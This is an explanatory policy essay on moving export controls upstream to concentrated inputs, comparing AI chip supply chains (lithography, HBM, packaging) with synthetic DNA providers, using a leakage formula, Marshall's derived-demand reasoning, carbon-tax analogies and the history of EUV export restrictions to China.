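# Moving controls upstream to inputs with fewer suppliers

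## Leakage, and how AI chips and synthetic DNA are made

An upstream control restricts something that the makers of a product have to buy, either instead of restricting the product itself or in addition. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of machines for making advanced chips, and since December 2024 it has also restricted exports of the memory used in artificial intelligence (AI) processors. Biosecurity researchers have proposed comparable measures for synthetic DNA, which commercial providers make to order for laboratories. Upstream controls attract interest because a government that restricts a product can bind only the producers within its reach, and buyers can then order from others.

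Leakage is production or purchasing that moves to places a control does not reach. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, on purchasing. She said in December 2024 that she had to make sure that "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". Production can move too. According to the same analysis, American makers of chipmaking equipment had spent five years expanding their factories abroad to keep shipping to China without breaking the letter of US law.

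The usual control for DNA is screening, in which a provider compares the ordered sequence with lists of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Most providers that screen do so voluntarily. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, explains that many others don't screen because the checks cost money, the benefit goes to the public at large, and a firm that screens risks losing customers to rivals that don't. A rule that binds only some providers therefore gives the rest a small price advantage.

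To estimate how much partial screening achieves, Sentinel Bio and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande modelled a malicious buyer of synthetic DNA who may give up before ordering, picks a provider, may or may not face a working check, and may try again. Raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% changed little. The benefit rose quickly only past 50 to 60%, and they set 80% as their target. The result depends on buyers not knowing which providers screen, and the model is available only on request. The United States, China and the European Union together have about 70% of the providers, so even a common rule in all three would fall short of the target unless firms elsewhere screened too.

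A control regime is the group of governments that apply and enforce a given control. The definition includes enforcement because a government may agree to a control without enforcing it. The Australia Group, an arrangement of 43 members that coordinates export licensing for chemical and biological goods, lists DNA synthesizers designed for sequences longer than 1,500 letters, but the Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) says it is unclear how consistently members follow the group's guidelines. Final producers are the firms that make the controlled product itself, whether AI chips or synthetic DNA. Upstream inputs are the machines, parts, materials and tools they must buy to make it.

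One argument for upstream controls is that they are easier to administer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Industry sources told CSIS that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, the electronics company Huawei and others had used shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment. Tracking shipments from one supplier, or even three, is far less work than judging every buyer. Another argument is that a ban on chips does little if the other side can buy the machines and make the chips at home. Whether an upstream control does better depends on whether producers outside the regime can manage without the input.

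### From machine parts to a finished AI processor

An AI processor combines logic chips, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of memory in a single package. Its supply chain starts with the parts of the machines that chip factories use. The most demanding of these machines are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light, and their largest builder is ASML of the Netherlands. In its *Strategic report* for 2025, ASML counts 5,100 suppliers, but one German firm, Carl Zeiss SMT, supplies all of its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML warns that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Many other parts of its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength, also have a single source, because a second would rarely be economical. heise online's *Lithography systems* names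 Trumpf, a German laser maker, alongside Zeiss as a supplier that limits how fast ASML can grow.

Factories make chips in repeated cycles. Deposition tools lay a thin film on the wafer, other tools add a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and a lithography machine exposes the pattern. Etching tools then carve the pattern into the film, and polishing tools flatten the surface for the next layer. The five leading equipment companies are ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, according to TechInsights' *WFE Market Share* (2025). Chinese firms have made progress in several categories. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, their share of the deposition market rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, while their share of lithography barely moved. Only ASML, Canon and Nikon sell commercially viable lithography systems,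 according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, and only ASML builds EUV machines.

The supply of less well-known inputs can be just as concentrated. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that around 2021, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, held 96% of the market for the tools that apply photoresist, and the United States held 96% of the market for chip-design software. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* cites a market-research estimate that three Japanese companies hold about 90% of the market for the photoresist that EUV machines need.

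The wafers then go through a fabrication plant. Most AI chip designers don't own one, so they hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic wafers for the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), by Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the island's share of the whole foundry market at over 78%. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives China 24% of wafer fabrication. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they must measure different things. Neither covers only the advanced plants that matter for AI. The main Chinese company running such plants is SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an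 older type that needs several exposures for the finest patterns.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate factories. It is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

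In advanced packaging, the last manufacturing step, TSMC places logic and memory chips side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The four American designers took roughly 80 to 85% of TSMC's capacity for this process in late 2025, and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of that year. They used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, because phones, computers and networking equipment need those too. Restricting memory or packaging would therefore affect almost only AI, while restricting logic wafers would also affect many other products.

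### From chemicals to assembled genes

Synthetic DNA has a shorter supply chain than AI chips and much cheaper equipment. Chemical companies supply raw materials to reagent makers, who turn them into phosphoramidites, the building blocks that each add one letter to a DNA strand. An oligonucleotide, or oligo, is a single strand of DNA or RNA up to a few hundred letters long. All synthetic oligonucleotide drugs depend on phosphoramidites, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Critical Raw Materials in Oligonucleotide Therapeutics*. A newer method, enzymatic synthesis, builds the strand with enzymes instead.

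Suppliers are hardest to count at these early steps. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the number of companies that make the raw chemicals or the enzymes. GII's *Phosphoramidite Market Share Analysis*, the summary of a commercial market study, names at least eleven phosphoramidite companies but doesn't give their market shares. Some of them, such as Twist Bioscience and GenScript, are better known for selling finished DNA.

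A synthesizer turns the reagents into a strand of a chosen sequence. Laboratories have been able to buy chemical synthesizers for short strands since the 1980s, and several manufacturers still sell them. The Institute for Progress survey of December 2024 listed only four companies selling or developing the newer generation of machines, which aims at longer DNA. DNA Script sold the only enzymatic benchtop synthesizer on the market, which cost $292,000 and could make strands of up to 120 letters. Telesis Bio sold a machine that joins fragments made elsewhere, and Evonetix and Switchback Systems had announced products but not released them.

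Almost all customers still order synthetic DNA by mail. Some providers sell short pieces called oligos, and others assemble short pieces into gene-length DNA, which is double-stranded and long enough to hold a whole gene. The Institute for Progress field guide counts roughly 200 gene-length providers worldwide, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. There are up to five times as many oligo makers.

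The Institute's two publications describe the synthetic DNA market differently. The 2024 publication described synthetic DNA as already highly commoditized, with some providers selling below cost. The 2026 guide calls gene-length DNA hard to commodify because demanding customers need very low error rates and the quality control to go with them. Each description may be accurate for different customers. The earlier one matters more for leakage, because when margins are that thin, even a cheap check can send an ordinary order to a competitor.

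One argument against moving controls upstream from synthetic DNA is that a DNA order reveals both the customer and the sequence they want, while a reagent order reveals only the customer. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and preferred DNA.

Supplier numbers at each step are as follows. A country's share is the share of sales made by companies headquartered there, except for gene-length DNA, where it is the share of providers.

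| Step | Suppliers | Main countries | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI chips** | | | |
| Optics for ASML's lithography machines | 1 (Carl Zeiss SMT) | Germany | 2025, ASML |
| Lithography machines, all types | 3 (ASML, Canon, Nikon) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Shares 2024, CSET; firms, Tom's Hardware |
| EUV lithography machines | 1 (ASML) | Netherlands | About 2021, Lin |
| Deposition tools | Several | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024, CSET |
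| Dry etching tools | Several | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024, CSET |
| EUV photoresist | 3 with about 90% | Japan | Undated, Digital Today |
| Logic wafers for the four leading US designers | 1 (TSMC) | Taiwan | May 2026, Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | South Korea 83%, United States 18% (rounded) | Second quarter 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) |
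| Advanced packaging for those designers | 1 (TSMC) | Taiwan | May 2026, Epoch AI |
| Finished AI processors | 4 leading US designers; Huawei and others in China | United States, China | May 2026, Epoch AI; 2024, CSIS |
| **Synthetic DNA** | | | |
| Raw chemicals and enzymes | No reliable public count | Unknown | None |
| Phosphoramidite reagents | At least 11 | No shares available | 2026, GII |
| Newer benchtop machines | 4, of which 2 had a product on sale | No shares available | December 2024, Institute for Progress |
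| Oligonucleotides | Up to about 1,000 (five times the gene-length count) | No shares available | June 2026, Institute for Progress |
| Gene-length DNA | About 200 | China 33%, United States 25%, EU 11% | June 2026, Institute for Progress |

Making an AI chip depends on a single firm at three or four steps, and most of those firms are outside the United States. Among the steps in making synthetic DNA whose suppliers have been counted well, none depends on a single firm. Newer benchtop synthesizers have the fewest suppliers of these, but that is because the product is new, not because rivals have failed to enter an old market.

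### Measuring concentration

Concentration means how few firms and governments account for the supply of an input. The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few firms. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

HBM makes a convenient example. Counterpoint Research gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The index is then

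50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913.

A year earlier the shares were 64%, 15% and 21%, and the index stood at 4,762. The three-firm share was 100% on both dates, so only the index changed as Samsung caught up. If the 200 gene-length providers were all the same size, each would hold 0.5% and the index would be 50. Real providers differ in size, so the true index must be higher, but the number of firms alone is not enough to calculate how much higher.

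Control regimes are made up of governments, so calculating the index by country is often more useful. South Korea's two HBM makers together hold 83% of the market, and the index by country is about 7,200. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, an online map of the chip industry, uses a simpler rule. It classes an input as most concentrated when firms from one country hold more than 75% of the market, and as moderately concentrated when firms from two or three countries together do. Lithography falls in the first category and deposition tools in the second. Gene-length DNA would just miss the second, because the top three countries hold an estimated 69% even when the European Union counts as one country. That estimate uses the number of providers in place of sales.

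Classifying companies by headquarters can mislead, though. ASML counts as Dutch throughout, but it also manufactures in Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and each of those governments has some control over what happens in its territory. CSET adds that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor guide to what a particular company can build.

### Kinds of control

The standard instrument is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before shipping. US officials review applications to send advanced HBM to China with a "presumption of denial", which in practice amounts to a ban. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to items that companies abroad make with American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools, so the rule applies to their memory. Some allied countries with equivalent controls are exempt from parts of these rules, which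 gives other governments a reason to adopt similar controls. A second instrument is refusal to sell, sometimes on a government's orders. In 2020 the United States restricted TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs, and it keeps a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to buy. A DNA provider can also turn down an order on its own initiative. Refusals depend on the third instrument, customer checks. Chip exporters have to look into warning signs about a buyer, and under the December 2024 rules makers of older HBM may sell to China only directly to the end user, and not for AI. The Institute for Progress guide cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on DNA customers cost $1.18 each, against $14.04 with a human reviewer. Buyers can still hide behind subsidiaries. A 2025 US rule would have extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by an organisation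 on the US list, but ASML reports that Washington suspended it until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China.

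## When a control on an input reaches producers outside the regime

A producer outside the control regime that loses its usual supplier of an input can keep working in four ways. It can buy from a maker in a country that doesn't apply the control, get the controlled item through diversion (resale, front companies or smuggling), use up stock it bought before the control began, or switch to a method that doesn't need the input. An upstream control reduces output outside the regime only if these options together don't let producers make as much as they want.

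### A formula for output after the control

A short formula adds up the four sources. It is a simplification for comparing inputs and doesn't come from a published model.

Yearly output outside the regime = the smaller of Q and (M + D + S/T)/a + B

Q is the number of units that producers outside the regime made each year before the control. M is the amount of the input that makers outside the regime supply each year, and D is the amount that arrives each year by diversion. S is the stock on hand when the control begins, which producers spread over T years. The letter a is the amount of input in one unit of the product, so dividing by a converts input into product. B is the number of units producers can make each year without the input.

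If the four sources are enough to maintain the old output, output stays at Q. Otherwise, the input shortage determines output, and economists say that the control binds.

A binding control on the input also counters leakage from rules on the finished product. Suppose such a rule sends customers for 100 units to producers abroad. With free access to the input, those producers would make Q + 100. If the input is short, they can't, because the extra orders don't increase M, D, S or B. The orders raise prices abroad but not output, and the governments concerned don't have to trace the customers.

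The formula simplifies by treating all producers outside the regime as a single firm and by holding M, D, a and B constant, although each of these variables tends to change once the input becomes scarce and expensive.

### A worked example

Suppose producers outside the regime make 400 units of a product a year, each using one unit of the input (a = 1). After the control, input makers outside the regime still supply 20 units a year, and diversion brings in 10. Producers also have a stock of 120 units of the input, which they spread over three years, and can make 50 units of the product a year by an older method. They therefore make 20 + 10 + 40 + 50 = 120 units in each of the first three years, and 80 a year once the stock runs out.

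Now suppose new producers of the input appear outside the regime and add 60 units to yearly supply in year 4, another 60 in year 5, and so on.

| Year | Input from outside makers | Diverted input | Input from stock | Units made without the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, each | 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 260 |
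| 7 | 260 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 320 |
| 8 | 320 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 380 |
| 9 | 380 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 400 (old level) |

Over the nine years, the producers make 2,060 units, compared with 3,600 without the control. The difference of 1,540 units is a little less than four years of normal output, and about 84% of it falls in the first five years. If no new makers had appeared, the nine-year total would have been 840 units.

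The value of a cut this size depends on the aim. A government that wants to slow another country's production of AI chips gains something from every chip that country doesn't make. A government worried about synthetic DNA has a different problem, since a malicious buyer may need only one order. Under Sentinel Bio's model of partial screening, the 80 units still in production could matter a good deal if they all came from providers that don't screen.

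### When the input is a durable machine

A chemical or a memory chip goes into one product and is gone. A machine goes on working for years, so the stock at the start of the control is the whole fleet that producers have already installed, and it doesn't run out after T years. The formula then needs two lines:

Machines this year = machines last year − machines worn out + machines from outside makers + diverted machines

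Output = the smaller of Q and (machines × yearly output per machine) + B

Suppose that producers outside the regime make 400 units a year on 40 machines, each making 10, and have no other way to make the product. If two machines wear out each year and no new ones arrive, output falls by only 20 units a year and is still 300 after five years. One diverted machine a year halves the decline. A diverted machine that lasts 20 years makes 200 units, so diverting it adds as much output as diverting enough of a consumable input for 200 units.

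A control on machines therefore works mainly by preventing growth. If the same producers had planned to add capacity for 100 units a year, they would have reached 900 units after five years. Under the control they make 300. Of the 600 missing units, 100 are due to wear and 500 to lost expansion. For a fast-growing industry, Q should be the output that producers would have reached without the control, because a comparison with the year before it began would hide most of the control's effect.

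Machines also need spare parts, repairs and often visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Like consumables, these have to be supplied repeatedly. If the regime stops supplying them and five machines fail each year instead of two, output after five years is 150. To counter this, producers can raise output per machine by running them for longer hours or wasting less of what the machines make.

### Five tests

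Each term in the formula corresponds to a question to ask about a proposed control. Because the terms are added, one large term is enough to defeat the control, even if the others are small.

The effect of a control on producers outside the regime depends first on how much of their output needs the input today. If half of them already use another method, the control can affect only the other half. Producers can also learn to use less of the input. If the input needed per unit of output in the worked example fell from 1 to 0.5, output in the first three years would be 190 units instead of 120, and 110 instead of 80 after that.

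The next factor is how much of the supply comes from countries whose governments will cooperate, which can't be determined from the number of firms. Suppose that one company makes the world's whole supply of an input and its government refuses to join the regime. All of its production then counts towards M, and output abroad stays at 400 despite the concentration. Twenty makers in a single cooperating country would be much better, provided that their government could monitor all of them. Even a small share of supply from outside the regime can be enough to defeat the control. If the world makes 8,000 units of the input a year and 5% comes from outside the regime, that is 400 units, which is all that the producers in the example need.

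Substitution is what producers could make without the input. It differs from need, because a firm may use an input only because it is the cheapest option. The substitute's quality also matters, so if the older method gives a chip that does half the work, two such chips should count as one unit of B.

The fourth test is the size of the stock, best measured in years of normal use. In the worked example, 120 units is less than four months' use, and stretching it over three years adds 40 units of output a year. To offset the control completely until the new makers caught up, producers would have needed 1,660 units, or just over four years' purchases. A long public debate before a control takes effect gives producers time to buy more.

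Entry time is how long new makers need before M starts to grow substantially. If the stock of the input lasts that long, the control creates no gap in supply. Entry also depends on someone deciding to build a replacement, and the control may itself persuade a large buyer or a government to pay for one.

### Ordinary users, and what a purchase reveals

The formula counts only output outside the regime. It leaves out harm to people who use the input for ordinary purposes, which can be the main reason not to control an input. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) studies how to tax exports of goods with both military and civilian uses, such as semiconductors and drones. In the simplest version of its model, which has two countries, the best tax on a good depends on the good's "military centrality" and "distortion centrality". Roughly, the tax should be higher if the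 good matters greatly to an opponent's forces and lower if taxing it would do wide economic damage.

High-bandwidth memory does well on this test because almost all of it goes into AI chips. Logic wafers and phosphoramidites do badly because many wafers go into other chips and drug makers depend on phosphoramidites. If one in twenty purchases of an input were for a worrying purpose, a licensing office would have to process nineteen harmless applications for every worrying one.

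The regime can lower this cost by letting its suppliers sell to any producer abroad that accepts a rule, such as a duty to screen DNA orders. The formula still works if Q, M and the other terms cover only the producers that refuse. The regime then has to verify that those that accepted follow the rule, which is much more work than checking that a shipment didn't leave port.

The other missing test is how much a purchase reveals about its purpose. A reagent order, unlike a DNA order, doesn't include the sequence. Whether that matters depends on the control's target. A government trying to limit a country's total production of advanced chips doesn't need to know what each chip is for. But a government trying to stop a rare misuser among thousands of ordinary laboratories needs to know what each order is for, and without that information it can only restrict everyone, restrict no one or investigate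 customers one by one.

### Marshall's rule and the profits of smuggling

Producers often don't buy less of an input, smuggled or otherwise, when scarcity makes it more expensive. The English economist Alfred Marshall explained why in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Builders hire plasterers because people want houses, so the demand for plasterers is a derived demand, one that depends on the demand for the finished product. Plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so Marshall reckoned that a rise of even 50% in those wages would add a very small percentage to the cost and hardly reduce the number of houses built.

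He listed four conditions under which a shortage of one input can raise its price a great deal:

- the input is essential, with no good substitute at a moderate price;
- buyers of the finished product would rather pay much more than go without it;
- the input makes up only a small part of the total cost;
- the other inputs become cheaper when production falls, which leaves more money for the scarce one.

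Marshall also gave the upper limit on what a producer can pay for an input, which is the price of the product minus the cost of everything else that goes into it. Suppose a product sells for $1,000, and the controlled input costs $20 and everything else $980. The control makes the product scarce outside the regime, and its price there rises to $1,300. A producer can now pay up to $1,300 − $980 = $320 for the input, sixteen times the old price, and still break even. If the input had cost $500 and everything else $500, the same rise in the product's price would let the producer pay up to $800, only 1.6 times the old price.

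A smuggler who buys at the old price and sells at the limit earns $300 per unit in both cases, but loses more per unit when customs officers seize a shipment of the $500 input. Ignoring other expenses, the smuggler breaks even if one in sixteen units of the $20 input gets through, compared with five in eight units of the $500 input. Smuggling a cheap input can therefore remain profitable at a seizure rate that would end the trade in an expensive one. D in the formula isn't fixed, and it tends to grow as output falls and the price gap widens.

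Marshall's fourth condition makes this worse in industries with expensive plants. If $400 of the $980 pays for a factory that is already built and idle, the owner can treat that money as spent and offer up to $1,300 − $580 = $720 for the input. The smuggler then needs one unit in thirty-six to arrive.

Later economists found that the small-share condition needs a qualification. John Hicks put the relationship into a formula in 1932, and Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give this version of it for the case where the other inputs are available in any quantity at a constant price:

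λ = σ + (η − σ)κ

Here λ is the elasticity of demand for the input, the percentage by which purchases fall when its price rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers replace the input with others, η is the elasticity of demand for the finished product, and κ is the input's share of total cost. If σ = 0.1, η = 1.5 and κ = 0.02, then λ = 0.128, and a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 1.3%. If κ is 0.5 instead, λ = 0.8 and the same price rise cuts purchases by about 8%.

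Hicks's result, as Peirson (1988) puts it in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, is that a smaller share makes demand for an input less responsive only when demand for the product is more elastic than substitution (η > σ). With σ = 2 and the other figures unchanged, λ is 1.99 for the small share and 1.75 for the large one, so a small share does not make demand less responsive when producers can easily replace the input. Marshall's rule holds for inputs with no good substitute, which are the only kind worth controlling.

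Chirinko and Mallick also found an error in the original derivation by Hicks, which treated the input's share of cost as constant. The share rises with the input's price when substitution is difficult. In the example above, an input that was 2% of the product's old price makes up about a quarter of the new price once producers pay $320 for it, so buyers begin to care what it costs. Marshall noted that his plasterers' example covered a short period. Given more time, builders learn to use less plaster or find other people to do the work.

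The arithmetic also leaves out some costs of smuggling. Small, light goods that sell in large numbers are easy to move through intermediaries. A machine that fills a room and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it is hard to divert at almost any price, and the manufacturer can track every one it sells. High-bandwidth memory lies between the two. It is small enough to ship quietly, but it makes up most of the component cost of leading AI chips, so Marshall's third condition doesn't hold for it. Its large share of component cost matters less if the finished chip sells for far more than its components cost, because the seller can pay for expensive memory out of its margin.

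The input's small share of the finished product's price has one advantage for governments. If customer checks added 10% to the price of the $20 input, the finished product would cost $2 more, or 0.2%. Ordinary buyers would hardly notice, so suppliers of a cheap input can afford much more careful checks than suppliers of a costly one.

### Taxing fuel at the mine and the well

Carbon taxes offer a comparison, and their leakage has been studied at length. A government can tax the carbon in fossil fuels when people burn them, or earlier, when the fuel leaves a mine, well or refinery. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) proposed the earlier point for the United States and counted the taxpayers involved. The country had about 146 petroleum refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles, so collecting the tax at refineries would be far cheaper than measuring exhaust.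 It had almost 450,000 gas wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Metcalf and Weisbach concluded that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points could cover 80% of American greenhouse gas emissions, and that modest extra effort would bring the figure close to 90%.

The saving from collecting a tax upstream depends on the fuel. In 2006 the United States had 1,438 operating coal mines and 1,470 coal-fired generating units. Taxing coal at the mine would hardly reduce the number of collection points, and Metcalf and Weisbach preferred it mainly because mine owners could also pay tax on the methane that escapes from coal seams. They generally advised taxing a fuel at the point between extraction and use where it is easiest to reach nearly all of it. For petroleum that point is the refinery, halfway down the chain. A US Treasury paper, reproduced in Tax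 Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, likewise expected a light administrative burden and considered both upstream and midstream collection.

Fuel is easier to control upstream than chips or DNA. A given amount releases the same carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so the tax office can learn nearly everything it needs from the sale. But asphalt keeps all of its carbon, chemical feedstocks keep about 62% and lubricants 9%, so Metcalf and Weisbach had to add tax credits for fuel that nobody burns. With DNA reagents, most purchases would need an exception, because nearly all of them are harmless.

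These figures describe a proposal. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, no carbon-pricing scheme collected at the mine or well, and the European Union's fell on power plants and large factories. But American coal and oil producers already paid smaller federal taxes, for miners' lung disease and for oil spills, so collecting at that point was practicable. The count of 3,000 covers collection points inside one country, so it shows that moving upstream makes a rule easier to administer at home but does not measure what happens abroad. Metcalf and Weisbach thought the United States would probably still need border taxes on imports from countries without a carbon price, and they warned that these would make a simple tax very difficult to administer.

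Weisbach and Kortum (2023), in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, explain the difficulty through the world price of energy. When one country taxes the burning of fuel, its industries buy less, the world price falls and foreign users burn more. When it taxes extraction instead, its own producers extract less, the world price rises and foreign users burn less, so leakage in the usual sense stops. But the higher price also leads foreign producers to extract more, which Weisbach and Kortum call extraction leakage. They propose combining the two taxes so that their effects on the world price offset each other. To reach a total of $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, a country might put $40 on extraction and $60 on emissions from domestic production.

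In the terms used for chips and DNA, extraction leakage is growth in M. A control makes the input scarce and expensive abroad, and makers outside the regime respond by producing more of it. How much more is the deciding question in the carbon literature as well. Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022), in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*, work out the best mix for a simple case with two regions, one of which taxes energy while the other does nothing. The ratio of the tax on extraction to the tax on consumption should equal the ratio of two foreign responses to price:

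extraction tax / consumption tax = (response of foreign demand) / (response of foreign supply)

By this rule, a split of 40 to 60 is right when foreign supply reacts to price one and a half times as strongly as foreign demand. If foreign producers can't expand at all, the whole tax should fall on extraction. The equivalent for export controls is an input that only cooperating countries can make, as long as no other country can make it. Fossil fuels are far from this extreme because many countries have oil, gas or coal, and the mixed tax addresses that problem.

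If foreign supply responds strongly, Weisbach and colleagues recommend bringing the countries responsible into the group that applies the tax. The same advice applies to export controls. A country that makes little of an input today but has the firms and engineers to expand quickly may be a more important member of the regime than one that makes a large amount but couldn't easily make more.

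## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

EUV machines come close to the extreme case in which no country outside the control regime can supply the input. ASML is the only company that makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China since 2019. Chinese factories still make AI processors on older DUV machines, but this takes more work and produces more waste.

### How the machine prints a pattern

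A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of a chip from a plate called a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. The light changes the photoresist where it lands, and a developing liquid then washes part of the photoresist away, leaving a stencil for the etching tools. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

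No laser produces enough EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, to run a factory, so the machine makes it from tin. About 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second fall through a vacuum chamber, each about a third as wide as a human hair, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects and sends into the rest of the machine.

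Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light travels through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, so the source has to be very powerful. The mask is also a mirror, with the pattern formed on it in light-absorbing material. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in step while a narrow strip of light sweeps across one area of about 26 by 33 millimetres, and the wafer then shifts to the next area.

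The smallest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength and the optics:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a dense pattern. The wavelength is λ, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the illumination and the chemistry of the photoresist. It can't fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure, and factories work a little above that. With k1 = 0.28, the two kinds of machine compare as follows:

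- DUV immersion: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = about 40 nanometres
- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33 = about 11.5 nanometres

DUV immersion machines reach an aperture of 1.35 because a film of water lies between the lens and the wafer. In air, the aperture can't exceed 1. ASML's newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and can print a half-pitch as small as about 7 nanometres. Names such as "7-nanometre chip" are marketing labels that don't match any dimension on the chip. The finest lines on a chip of that class have a half-pitch of roughly 15 to 20 nanometres, which is too fine for one DUV exposure but easily printed with one EUV exposure.

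ASML is the only company to have mastered EUV at scale, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon worked on the technology but gave it up. ASML started work on EUV in the 1990s and delivered its first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. Few companies could have funded such long development alone. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and contributed to its research budget, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources. It later bought almost a quarter of its optics supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT. A newcomer would need its own machine design, equivalents of Cymer and Zeiss, and a chipmaker willing to risk production on an untried machine. Chipmakers worldwide have bought only a few hundred EUV machines, so a second maker would have few sales from which to recover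 its costs.

### From one cancelled sale to limits on older machines

According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the control began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer at the last minute. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the newsletter amuse on X, reports that the machine contained too little American content for Washington to stop the sale under its own rules, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister. It adds that American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment and that the export licence lapsed. The newsletter opposes new legislation and tells the story to argue that diplomacy is enough, but its account of the outcome matches IO+'s.

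Chinese chipmakers turned to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which they could still buy freely. The Dutch government extended its licensing to the most capable DUV immersion models in 2023. In September 2024 it also took over the licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington. The rules for these older models apply to particular buyers, so a Chinese company that isn't on a restricted list, or a factory that doesn't make advanced chips, can usually still get them.

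Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five leading equipment companies in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, reported these figures in October 2025, based on sales data it collected from the companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 70% of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025).

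China's share of ASML's revenue was lower, about 40% of equipment sales in 2024, because each EUV machine sold elsewhere costs far more than a DUV machine. It fell to 19% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By then, however, Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

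The committee took the companies' figures as accurate. It criticized the rules for allowing so many sales and was not looking for illegal ones. Restricting named buyers had some effect on them, but Chinese firms set up or used others that weren't yet on the list. The committee found that Lam Research, an American maker of etching tools, may have moved some sales to such unlisted buyers between 2023 and 2024. It recommended banning sales of all DUV immersion machines to anyone in China, so that regulators would not have to work out which buyer is behind which factory. If the Netherlands and Japan refused, the committee wanted Washington to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

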